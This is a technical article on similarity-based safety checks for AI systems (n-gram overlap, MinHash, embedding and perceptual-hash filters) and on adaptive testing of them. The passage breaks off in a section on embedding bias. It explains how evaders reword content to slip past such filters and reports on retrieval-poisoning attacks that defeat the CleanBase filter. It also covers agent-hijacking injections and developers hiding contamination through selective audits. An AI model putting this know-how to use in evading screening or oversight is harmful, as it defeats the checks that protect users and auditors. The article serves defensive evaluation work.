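# Similarity-based safety checks and deliberate evasion

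## How similarity checks work and why small changes matter

A similarity check flags an item when its measured likeness to a reference item passes a threshold. The reference items may be prompts that a company has judged harmful, images that investigators have identified as illegal, the questions of a published test for language models, or the documents in a model's training data. These checks need little computation, and they catch things that a search for identical files would miss, like a photo saved in another format or a web page with a new footer. Their weakness is that they measure shared words, nearby numbers or similar patches of light and dark, which are only indirect evidence of what the operator wants to know, such as whether an item is harmful or whether a model was trained on a question. An evader, meaning anyone who changes an item on purpose so that a check misses it, alters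 the measured features while keeping the property the operator cares about. Evaders can be users, data suppliers, model developers or audited companies.

AI developers and their overseers use similarity checks for four main purposes. A chat service can screen prompts and answers by comparing them with harmful examples, much as platforms compare uploaded images with banned ones. Teams that prepare training data use the checks to remove hazardous documents and repeated text. Evaluators search training data for contamination, which is the presence of test questions or their equivalents, because training on them can inflate a model's score. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) lists word overlap and embedding similarity among the methods for detecting contamination when the investigator has the training data. Auditors test for memorization, a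 model's ability to reproduce particular training text, which also requires a rule for when two passages count as the same.

### Represent, compare, apply a threshold

Similarity checks all follow nearly the same procedure. *Approximate Matching* (Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues, 2014), a guide to terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as follows. An algorithm extracts features from each item and packs them into a compact digest. A second function compares two digests and returns a score, ideally between 0 for no similarity and 1 for high similarity. The operator then picks a threshold, usually by experiment, and any score at or above it counts as a match. Items a and b therefore match when sim(f(a), f(b)) ≥ τ, where f makes the digest, sim compares two digests and τ is the threshold.

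The result of a similarity check depends mostly on which features it compares. The guide gives the example of the strings "ababa" and "cdcdc", which share an alternating pattern but no letters. Either feature is a valid basis for comparison, but a check that compares letters will never find a copy that keeps only the pattern.

Exact matching is the strictest similarity check. Two files match only if every character is the same, which software usually tests by comparing cryptographic hashes, short codes that in practice are the same only for identical files. The check gives a yes-or-no result with essentially no false alarms, but adding one space to a file is enough to prevent a match.

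N-gram overlap is looser than exact matching because it looks for shared runs of n consecutive words, characters or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest version, in which a text counts as a member of a dataset if it shares at least one n-gram with any document there. Setting n to the full length of the text is the same as exact matching, and smaller values match more texts. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4 for contamination, while Meta used runs of 8 tokens for Llama 3. The usual guidance, from *Finding Similar Items*, a chapter of the textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets* (Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman, 2014), is to make n large enough that any given run is unlikely to appear in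 any given document. Five characters are enough for emails, and nine are safe for long documents such as research articles. However, Liu and colleagues found it difficult to name any single n that works for deciding what a model has trained on.

### One changed word

Sharing a single run is a crude criterion, so many pipelines measure how much two texts share. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct runs that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in at least one of them:

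J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sentence "The committee voted to approve the new safety rules" has nine words and therefore seven three-word runs. Replacing "approve" with "accept" changes the three runs that contain it and leaves the other four intact. The original and edited sentences then share four of ten distinct runs, so their Jaccard similarity is 4/10, or 0.4, down from 1 before the edit. This edit barely changes the meaning, but replacing "approve" with "reject" would reverse it and give the same score.

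A single edit lowers the score less in a longer text. Changing one word in the middle of a 200-word text breaks 3 of its 198 three-word runs, which leaves a similarity of about 0.97. The placement of edits also matters. Replacing twenty consecutive words in that text leaves the score at 0.80, whereas replacing twenty scattered words can lower it to about 0.53. Ordinary copying tends to produce changes in blocks, such as a new header or a missing paragraph. N-gram measures suit near-duplicates of that kind (copies with small changes to their wording). They are much less effective at detecting semantic duplicates, which carry the same content in different words.

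Jaccard similarity also depends on the relative size of the two items. If a 50-word test question is copied whole into a 5,000-word web page, the two share only 48 of the page's 4,998 runs, so the score is just under 0.01. Breitinger and colleagues therefore distinguish resemblance, which counts unmatched features on both sides, from containment, which may ignore the surplus in the larger object. The same copied question would have a containment score of 1. A claim that a dataset is free of some text therefore means little unless the reader knows which score was used.

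### Finding candidates in a large collection

Comparing every pair of documents soon becomes impractical. A million documents make half a trillion pairs, which would take almost six days to compare on a laptop even at a microsecond per pair, according to the textbook chapter. MinHash is the standard shortcut. In principle, it shuffles all possible runs into a random order and records which of each document's runs comes first. For two documents, only the runs that occur in at least one of them matter, and each of these is equally likely to come first. The recorded runs match exactly when the first of these runs occurs in both documents. The probability of a match is therefore the number of shared runs divided by the number of distinct runs in the two documents, which is their Jaccard similarity.

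Repeating this with 100 shuffles (in practice, 100 hash functions) gives each document a signature of 100 numbers. The signature is then split into, say, 20 bands of 5 numbers, and a pair of documents becomes a candidate if all five numbers match in at least one band. If the true similarity is s, a given band matches with probability s^5 and no band matches with probability (1 − s^5)^20, so the search retrieves the pair with probability 1 − (1 − s^5)^20. This probability is about 0.9996 at s = 0.8 and about 0.19 at s = 0.4, the value for the committee sentence.

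The numbers of bands and rows fix where this curve rises and how steeply. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which documents a cleaned collection of Somali web pages, used three-word runs with 16 bands of 4 rows. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), an early application of the method to language-model data, used five-word runs and 9,000 hash values per document in 450 bands of 20. The banding formula gives these retrieval probabilities:

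| Jaccard similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 16 bands of 4 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.000005 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.0004 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.975 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.9998 | 0.995 |

(The Somali paper prints 0.984 for a similarity of 0.8 and 0.632 for 0.5, which do not quite follow from its own formula.)

After retrieving candidate pairs, both pipelines computed each pair's exact Jaccard similarity and required a score of about 0.8. The 2021 pipeline also required a high score on edit similarity, a measure based on how many changes turn one text into the other. A pair at 0.4 would fail the exact comparison even if the search happened to retrieve it.

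Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent version of the same design. While selecting post-training tasks for Beam, an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters, the company cut each sample into overlapping runs of seven characters, retrieved likely matches with MinHash and banding, and verified them by exact Jaccard similarity. It counted two training samples as duplicates at 0.95, but lowered the cutoff to 0.80 if either sample belonged to an evaluation, to catch a broader range of contamination. On seven-character runs, swapping "approve" for "accept" gives a similarity of about 0.59, below both cutoffs. The company acknowledges that the method does not assess meaning, and that paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents can all score low.

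### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Embeddings are the obvious answer to paraphrase. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text or image so that similar items get nearby lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point the same way. One multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors:

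cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. Because the model learned from large amounts of text, "accept" and "approve" can have similar embeddings even though they share few letters.

Wording still strongly affects the similarity score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that inserting "not" into a long sentence about grant funding left the cosine similarity at 0.98. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that similarity between numbers followed their spelling more than their value for 19 of 24 models.

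The most direct evidence on deployed checks comes from *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), an audit of software that uses cosine similarity to decide whether two texts still mean the same thing. One production guard was supposed to raise an alarm when the cosine similarity between a rewritten instruction and the original fell below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 meaning-breaking changes. One of these changed an instruction to withhold a study drug into an instruction to administer it, yet the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9608. This happens because reversing an instruction takes only a word or two, whereas restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. In these texts, the natural reversals had a word-level Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for the faithful full rewrites.

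Embeddings do carry some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine model configurations rated the paraphrase as closer in roughly 79 to 90 percent of comparisons, where chance is 50. These percentages are rough because the test sets had only ten pairs per condition and a single annotator. The production guard's failure on all 56 changes is less likely to be due to sampling, though it concerns only one system. A similarity check against a list of harmful prompts may therefore miss a harmful request that has been reworded, and may flag a harmless sentence that uses nearly the same words as a listed prompt.

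### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a short code for an image, designed so that images that look alike get similar codes. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes a simple example. The software turns the image grey, shrinks it and divides it into a 5 by 5 grid. Each square gets a 1 or a 0 depending on whether it is lighter or darker than the average of all the squares, and the 25 digits, in order, are the hash. Average hashing, a version in common use, does this with an 8 by 8 grid and produces 64 digits. Software compares two hashes by counting the positions where they differ, so a low number means a close match. Other perceptual hashing methods describe the image as a sum of waves or run it through a neural network.

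Changing the file format or adding a small logo hardly affects such averages, so the codes change little with everyday handling. They describe the whole picture rather than the object in it. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

### Why stability leaves room for errors

Cryptographic hashes have the opposite design goal. The smallest change to the input should produce a completely different code, which cryptographers call the avalanche effect. In its strict form, flipping one input bit flips each output bit with a probability of one half, so a 256-bit hash changes in about 128 places. An outsider cannot steer the output by making small changes to the input, and it is practically impossible to find two different files with the same hash. However, these hashes cannot find near-duplicates,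 because the hash of a slightly cropped photograph is as far from the original's hash as that of any other photograph.

A similarity code must stay nearly the same when the input changes slightly, so it cannot also have the avalanche effect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this argument about semantic caches in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*. These caches reuse a stored answer when a new prompt's embedding is close enough to an old one, so unrelated prompts can collide. The argument applies to every method above except exact matching. A stable code matches a range of inputs around each reference item. Someone can change an item enough to move it outside that range while keeping what matters to a human reader, and items within the range may not have the same content as the reference.

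Suppose a check on 64-bit image hashes tolerates differences in up to 10 positions. About 184 billion codes would then match each reference hash. That is only one in a hundred million of all possible codes, but with a list of a million banned images, the chance of an accidental match rises to about 1 percent per upload, even if codes were spread evenly. In practice they are not, because images with large plain areas have similar codes. Meta's PDQ hash includes a quality score to flag such images for that reason. Ofcom also reproduces a pair of unmanipulated photographs that look nothing alike but have the same hash under Apple's NeuralHash.

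### Moving the threshold

The operator can shrink or enlarge the neighbourhoods by moving the threshold. Shrinking them raises the miss rate (the share of harmful items that the check fails to flag), while enlarging them raises the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless items that it flags). With a fixed representation, no threshold setting lowers both rates.

The software in *CREDENCE* (2026) flags two factual claims as duplicates when their cosine similarity exceeds 0.92. Lowering the cutoff to 0.80 raised the reported share of duplicates by 10 to 11 percentage points, but many of the added matches were distinct claims on the same topic. Raising it to 0.95 cut the share by 2 to 3 points and missed true paraphrases such as "X said Y" and "According to X, Y". *FineVision* (2025), a training collection of pictures and text, uses a cutoff of 0.95 for images, chosen by manual tuning. Charts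 with the same template but different numbers scored just above that cutoff, while hand drawings that were real duplicates scored just below it, so no single cutoff could classify both correctly.

Thresholds also don't transfer from one system to another. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), which looked for semantic duplicates of test questions in training data, found a practical cutoff between 0.5 and 0.6, and almost no duplicates below about 0.35. Using the 0.92 threshold from *CREDENCE* for that task would have missed a great many duplicates. Frias found cosine cutoffs ranging from 0.30 to 0.95 in nine pieces of software. If a developer reports removing everything above 0.9, readers can learn very little from that figure without knowing the embedding model and the kind of material.

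Which error is worse depends on the job. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) uses a strict threshold to collect paraphrases for training a safety filter, because a false paraphrase corrupts the training data, whereas rejecting a true one only makes the dataset smaller. When screening for banned images, a miss is worse than a false alarm, but false alarms become a serious problem at large volumes. If a check with a miss rate of 5 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent screens a million harmless images and 100 banned ones, it flags 95 banned images and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten is correct.

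Regulators have started to write this trade-off into rules. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), which went before Parliament in June 2026, would have large search engines use perceptual hashes to detect intimate images shared without consent. Providers should balance precision (the share of flagged items that belong to the target) against recall (one minus the miss rate), review the balance at least every six months and keep a written record of it. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* adds that a setting that favours recall is likely to need more human reviewers. The draft code tells providers to weigh three factors when they set the balance, one being the risk of harm on the service and the other two concerning false positives, but it does not list deliberate alteration of images.

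### Ordinary data and chosen inputs

A low miss rate on ordinary data is weak evidence that a check will catch evaders. If the items a check should catch are divided into kinds, and kind k makes up a share w_k of the total and has a miss rate m_k, then the overall miss rate is the sum of w_k × m_k. In a test set drawn from ordinary data, the shares reflect how copies happen to vary, and most copies vary little. An evader chooses the shares and can submit only the kind with the highest miss rate.

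The two figures can lie far apart even when nobody is trying to evade the check. In *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, Gupta (2026) tested five methods for deciding whether two supplier records belong to the same corporate group. The strongest found 100 percent of the true pairs with identical names, 49.9 percent of those that shared a distinctive word, and 4.2 percent of those that shared none. This averages to about 67 percent across the benchmark, where 55 percent of true pairs have identical names. On a set made up only of pairs with no distinctive word in common, the same method would find 4.2 percent. Better comparison would hardly help with those pairs, because seven methods of retrieving candidates, including embeddings, together missed 93.2 percent of them before any comparison took place.

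Finding few document pairs near a similarity cutoff doesn't show that a check will catch deliberate evasion. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* reported few pairs close to its cutoffs and inferred that its procedure had captured most of the near-duplicates. That inference is fair for accidental copies. Web pages get copied nearly whole or not at all, so having few pairs near the cutoff suggests a natural gap between copies and unrelated pages. But an evader who knows roughly where the cutoff is can produce documents that score below it, and those scores look like the scores of unrelated text.

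Tuning a check on one's own examples is no more reassuring. Frias tried to repair the drift guard with a rule that used both cosine similarity and word overlap. The rule's accuracy was 0.750 on the project's own set of instructions but 0.533 on a set from a separate writing session, where random guessing would score 0.5. Nobody in that experiment was trying to get past the guard. Measuring how it performs when somebody is trying requires an adaptive test, in which the evader knows about the check and designs changes to get past it.

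## Testing a check against someone who wants to pass it

An adaptive test gives a usable result only if the tester first states the claim that the check must support, names the evader, lists what that person can change, see and try, defines what must survive a change, and fixes the false-alarm rate. The tester then designs changes to evade the check and reports the misses. Someone who leaves these decisions until later can fit them to the result, for instance by deciding that a prompt that got through was not very harmful after all.

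### Stating a claim that a test can refute

No test can confirm that a filter stops harmful prompts in general. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that although one failure shows a system to be insecure, no period without failures shows it to be secure, because a failure may still come. Testers can check a narrower claim, such as "a user who has 100 tries and sees only whether the service answers will get fewer than 5 percent of these requests answered". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing image classifiers against deliberately altered inputs, recommends stating a threat model, which describes the evader's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, it argues, a claim about a defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

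The claim can come from a company's usage policy. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a rule against using a model to carry out malicious cyberattacks. The developer turns this rule into a requirement that safeguards prevent such use, and states which threat actors it has in mind and what it assumes about them.

The tester should normally assume that the evader knows how the check works. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A similarity threshold is a weak secret because a user who sees enough accepted and rejected items can estimate it.

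### The evader in each use

The four main uses of similarity checks involve evaders with very different powers:

| Use | Evader | Can change | Can see | What must survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening prompts, answers and images | User | Own prompts and uploads | The filter's response | Harm |
| Filtering training data | Data supplier | Some of the documents | Any published details of the filter | Harm |
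| Searching training data for test questions | Developer | Training data, model and published audit | Nearly everything | Test advantage |
| Auditing memorization | Audited company | Model, output filters and published audit | Nearly everything except an auditor's private tests | Recoverable text |

A user knows little about the check but can try to pass it many times. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how repeated attempts affected attacks on agents running an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers placed malicious instructions in data that the agents would read and counted how often the agents followed them. Across five malicious tasks, the attacks' average success rate was 57 percent after one attempt and 80 percent after 25. The test did not involve a similarity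 check, but the same concern applies to any filter that lets users resubmit.

A data supplier gets less feedback, since it may never learn which of its documents reached the training set. But if the developer has published the filter's settings, the supplier can practice evading the filter on its own computer. Reflection AI, for example, published the run length and both cutoffs that it used to filter tasks for Beam. Publishing the settings also lets outsiders find faults in a filter, so it is better to test the filter against a supplier who knows them than to assume that nobody does.

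Developers are the hardest evaders to test against because they may control the evidence. They can choose the training data, train the model to conceal what it learned, and decide which audit to publish. Suppose a model is contaminated and each of five independent audits has a 60 percent chance of detecting it. The chance that at least one audit misses it is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92 percent, and the developer could publish only that audit. An adaptive test of an audit therefore has to let the evader report results selectively, and someone the developer cannot overrule has to report the test's results.

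### What must survive, and at what false-alarm rate

Much research on image classifiers limits the evader to small changes in pixel values. Carlini and colleagues note that this restriction doesn't suit every field. In malware detection, the evader can change a program's code as much as they like, provided it still does its damage. Similarity checks need to be tested the same way, against an evader who can make any change that preserves the harmful effect.

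For a harmful prompt, reviewers can judge whether the new version is still a request for the same thing, or the tester can examine how the model responds to it. For a test question, the tester can train one copy of a model with the altered question and another without it, then compare their scores on the original. For memorized text, the tester could see whether a reader can reconstruct the protected passage from the model's output. None of these judgements should rely on the similarity score that the check uses, because a tester who counted every low-scoring item as different would never find a miss.

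A change that destroys the property does not count as a miss, but it does lower the evader's success rate. Suppose a tester rewords 100 harmful prompts, 60 of the new versions are still harmful, and the filter lets 30 of those through. The miss rate is 50 percent (30 of 60), while the evader's success rate is 30 percent (30 of 100). The same filter can look much better or worse if a report gives only one of these figures.

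The tester also has to fix the false-alarm rate in advance, since lowering the threshold far enough would catch almost any rewording. A simple way is to score a large sample of harmless items from ordinary use, choose the threshold that flags, say, 0.1 percent of them, and keep it for the whole test. Harmless items on the same topics as the listed ones are the most likely to cause false alarms, so the sample should include them.

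### Designing changes against the check

An adaptive test begins after the operator has fully specified the check. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) compares the final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on held-out test data. If the operator changes the check in response to the results, the old attack is no longer adaptive, and the tester has to design another with knowledge of the new version.

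Testing a check against a standard set of attacks is not enough. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) observes that many academic evaluations do this, and so leave out an attacker who studies the defence and adapts to it. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, the best one succeeded in 81 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for the best existing attack. They developed the attacks on some tasks and measured success on others, so the increase did not come only from fitting the attacks to the test cases.

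The result of a test also depends on how much effort goes into the attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. A small team that finds no successful attack in a week has tested much less than the contest did.

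An attack may fail because it was badly designed. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes building a deliberately vulnerable version of the defence and running the same attack on it. For a similarity check, this version could flag only much closer matches, so it should miss many reworded items. If the tester's changes cannot get past even that version, their failure against the real check is poor evidence that the check works.

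Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to weigh a failed attack. If a testing campaign would succeed against 90 percent of weak systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones, its failure reduces the odds that the tested system is weak by a factor of nine. If it would instead succeed against 85 percent of acceptable systems, its failure reduces those odds by only a third. These rates are hypothetical, and the one for acceptable systems is hard to estimate in practice, but the example shows why an attack's high success rate against other systems doesn't by itself make it a good test.

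Testers should also combine results across the kinds of change they tried. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting the share of items on which at least one variant of an attack succeeded, alongside the average and best results for single variants. If three kinds of rewording each get a different 20 of 100 items past a check, an evader who tries all three can get 60 past it, even though the average and best single results are both 20 percent.

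### CleanBase

*CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both ordinary and adaptive results for a similarity check against malicious data suppliers. The check protects systems in which a language model answers questions using documents retrieved from a database. An evader publishes documents that later enter the database, hoping to make the system give a chosen answer to certain questions. Planting several similar documents for the same question makes this more likely to work, so CleanBase looks for suspiciously similar groups instead of comparing documents with a list of known bad ones.

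CleanBase embeds each document and links it to the 10 documents with the highest cosine similarity. It estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarity scores from a random half of the links, and keeps only links that score above μ + 2.5σ. It then flags every document in a group of three or more that are all linked to one another.

In the ordinary tests, Jin and colleagues ran nine existing attacks on six databases that held between about 5,000 and 5.4 million documents. The average false-alarm rate was about 1.9 percent, and the average miss rate ranged from 0 to 34 percent depending on the attack. The false-alarm rate reached 4 percent on one database of 5.2 million documents, so CleanBase would remove about 200,000 harmless ones. The team found that removing them had little effect on answer quality, because other documents usually contained the same information.

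For the adaptive tests, the team modified two versions of the attack that had best resisted CleanBase. The black-box evader knew the algorithm but not its settings, and used a language model to reword the planted documents so that they were less alike. The average miss rate rose from 5.7 to 20.3 percent. The white-box evader knew all the settings and both embedding models, and optimized the documents to be less similar to one another while remaining easy to retrieve. The average miss rate rose from 34.2 to 96.1 percent, and in three of the six databases CleanBase missed every planted document. The average false-alarm rate stayed at 1.9 percent in both tests. CleanBase also cannot detect an evader who plants only one or two documents per question, since they never form a group of three.

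Jin and colleagues reply that changing the documents to evade the filter usually weakens the attack, even when no filter is present. Their figures show this in 9 of 12 comparisons. For the white-box attack, the average success rate without a filter fell from 48.8 to 38.7 percent after the evader made the documents less similar. Turning the filter on lowered it only slightly further, to 37.3 percent. The filter removed very few of this evader's documents, so its main benefit was to force the evader to use a weaker attack.

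The filter was much more useful against the black-box evader, reducing the success rate of the changed documents from 46.8 to 20.0 percent. These results justify using CleanBase where evaders are unlikely to know its settings, but they don't support Jin and colleagues' broader conclusion that it is robust to adaptive attackers. The researchers acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may exist and that the method has no provable security guarantee.

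### What no misses in 100 trials means

Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts and the check catches all of them. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^100. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

The test is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3 percent. At any higher rate, a clean result would occur less than one time in twenty. For n clean trials, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety analysts use the same "rule of 3" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. Lowering the bound to 1 percent takes about 300 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

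A 3 percent miss rate may still be too high for a filter that allows repeated attempts. If each try had an independent 3 percent chance of getting through, a user with 25 tries would have about a 53 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and reworded copies of the same item usually are not. Suppose the 100 attempts consist of ten versions each of ten documents. If the check always catches either all versions of a document or none, the tester has only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26 percent. The correct bound usually lies between this extreme and the bound for 100 independent trials, so Kaur recommends a statistical model that estimates how strongly results agree across versions of the same document.

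Adaptive testing further reduces the number of trials. If an expert makes 100 attempts, basing each on the results of the previous ones, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. After one failed campaign, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the chance that another such campaign would succeed is 95 percent, so counting the 100 attempts as separate trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

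Even a correctly calculated upper bound on a check's miss rate applies only to the kind of attack the tester sampled. CleanBase caught every document from the simplest attack in all six databases, so a tester who ran 100 independent trials of that attack alone could have reported an upper bound of 3 percent. The same check missed 96.1 percent of the documents from the white-box attack. With more trials of the simple attack, the tester would have lowered the bound but learned nothing about the white-box attack.

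Random testing can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials have only about a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure, but an evader can search for one and then use it repeatedly.

Better statistics can solve some of these problems. Testers often check their results as they go and stop when the numbers look good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence bound. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on the probability that the next use of an AI system will produce a type of failure that testing has not yet found. This bound remains valid whenever the tester stops. The basic method assumes that test inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution of real use, and an extension handles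 known differences between test inputs and real use. An evader who reads the test report and invents a new strategy changes the distribution of real use in a way the tester could not have known.

### What a test report must disclose

Published reports often omit the basic counts. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact number of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. None reported how strongly the trials depended on one another. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can satisfy every item on a checklist and still be ineffective, but without the following information a reader cannot tell what a low miss rate means:

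- the claim under test, the evader's goal, and what the evader could change, see and try;
- the exact version of the check, including its features or embedding model, reference items and threshold, and any changes since the test;
- the false-alarm rate at that threshold and the harmless items behind it;
- the rule for deciding whether a changed item kept its harm, test advantage or recoverable text, who applied it, and how many items failed it;
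- the kinds of change that testers tried, what they knew about the check, and how much time and how many queries they used;
- what happened when they ran the same changes against a deliberately weakened check;
- what counted as one trial, the exact numbers of independent trials and misses, and how many versions came from each original item;
- the miss rate for each kind of change, the share of items that got through under at least one of them, and the effect of repeated tries;
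- the upper confidence bound, with the kind of attempt that it covers;
- who ran the test, who could block its publication, and whether there were other tests with unpublished results;
- when the operator will repeat the test, and which changes to the check or new forms of evasion would require an earlier one.

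## Screening prompts and answers by embedding similarity

A chat service can embed each incoming prompt, compare it with a list of harmful prompts and refuse it if it is too similar to any of them. It can screen its model's answers in the same way, using a list of harmful answers. A user trying to evade these checks controls every word of the prompt but has only indirect control over the answer.

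### Building the filter

Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*. The operator collects known harmful prompts from public repositories, research datasets and its own testers, embeds them with one model, and stores each embedding with a label for the type of threat. The operator then sets a threshold for how similar a new prompt may be to the stored ones, and adds new attacks to the list as they appear.

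*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) describes a filter of this kind in detail. Its researchers took 15,237 unsafe English prompts from a public dataset, removed duplicates, malformed entries and very short prompts, and kept a prompt only if at least one of two other safety models also rated it unsafe. That left 13,811. Each embedding f(x) has 1,024 entries and a length of 1. The score of a new prompt x is its cosine similarity to the closest entry c in the list C, which is then just f(x)·c:

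s(x) = max over c in C of f(x)·c

For the threshold, the researchers chose the value that caught the most harmful prompts while flagging no more than 1 percent of harmless ones.

That limit becomes harder to meet as the list grows, because each entry can cause more false alarms. If no two entries matched the same harmless prompt, each of the 13,811 entries could match, on average, fewer than one harmless prompt in a million to stay within the limit. An operator who keeps adding entries may therefore have to raise the threshold, and the filter would then catch fewer reworded versions of existing entries.

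### Nearest example, centroid or trained classifier

A filter can avoid searching a long list by comparing each prompt with the centroid, the average of all the listed embeddings. This works if the listed items form one tight cluster. But if a list holds two very different harmful prompts, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), each has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the centroid, while a harmless prompt whose embedding happens to lie halfway between them scores 1. A filter that compares each prompt with its nearest listed example would instead score the harmful prompts 1 and the harmless one 0.71. A third option is to train a classifier on both harmful and harmless examples, so that it learns a boundary between the two groups.

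Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, compared a centroid with a trained classifier for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls. Their filter was an allow-list, which refuses any question that is too far from the approved topic, so a user evades it by making an unrelated question look more similar to the approved ones. The team averaged the embeddings of 86 genuine questions to get the centroid. They trained the classifier, a linear support vector machine (SVM), on the same 86 questions and 86 off-topic ones. They then put one to five randomly chosen export-control terms in front of other off-topic questions and counted how many the filters still refused. The results for the larger test set, which had 336 questions, were:

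| Embedding model | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | SVM, 1 term | SVM, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 78% | 20% | 89% | 57% |
| Japanese BERT | 71% | 58% | 96% | 64% |
| Multilingual E5 | 55% | 9% | 98% | 68% |
| BGE-M3 | 71% | 29% | 97% | 70% |
| BGE Gemma 2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% |

With four of the five embedding models, the SVM refused more of the questions containing stray terms than the centroid did, at every number of added terms. The centroid did better only with the fifth model, which took about ten times as long to run as the smallest. Rzepka and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the centroid is more robust than the SVM. They suggest that stray terms pull a question away from the tight core of the topic.

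Even the 100 percent figure is hard to interpret, because both test sets contained only off-topic questions and a filter that refused everything would have scored the same. The study used all 86 genuine questions to build the filters, so it could not measure how often they would wrongly refuse new ones. The added terms were also random, and an evader who chose terms to get past the filter might succeed more often.

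### The case for similarity filters

The best argument for these filters is that they need little computation and are quick to update. Comparing a prompt with all 13,811 entries takes about 14 million multiplications, far fewer than a language model with a billion parameters needs to produce one token. Embedding the prompt takes more computation than the comparison, but Rzepka and colleagues ran all of their filters on a laptop. When a new attack starts to circulate, the operator can embed an example and add it to the list within minutes, without retraining anything.

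Ordinary rewording also tends to change an embedding only slightly. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 search questions with paraphrases written by a language model. With one common embedding model, 99 percent of the pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.84, well above the scores of randomly paired questions. A filter could therefore catch many users who repeat a known attack in their own words. However, random pairs are easy to distinguish from paraphrases because they rarely share a topic.

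The filter did less well against elaborate prompts. Jaiswal and colleagues tested several defences on small open models, using 74 long, structured attack prompts per model. With the embedding filter in place, about 25 to 30 percent of the prompts still succeeded against the larger models. Keyword and pattern matching did worse, with up to 42 percent succeeding on one model. The best defence was a second language model that reviewed each answer, with success rates of zero on two models and about 10 percent on another. The team used different prompts to test the models without defences, so these figures show which defences worked better but not how much the embedding filter reduced the risk.

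### A direction that all embeddings share

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, found that the embeddings of unrelated texts all lean in a common direction, and that evaders can exploit this bias to make embedding-based safeguards unreliable. Their proposed correction is to estimate the average embedding μ from a large sample of text, subtract it from each embedding e and rescale the result to a length of 1:

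e′ = (e − μ) / ‖e − μ‖

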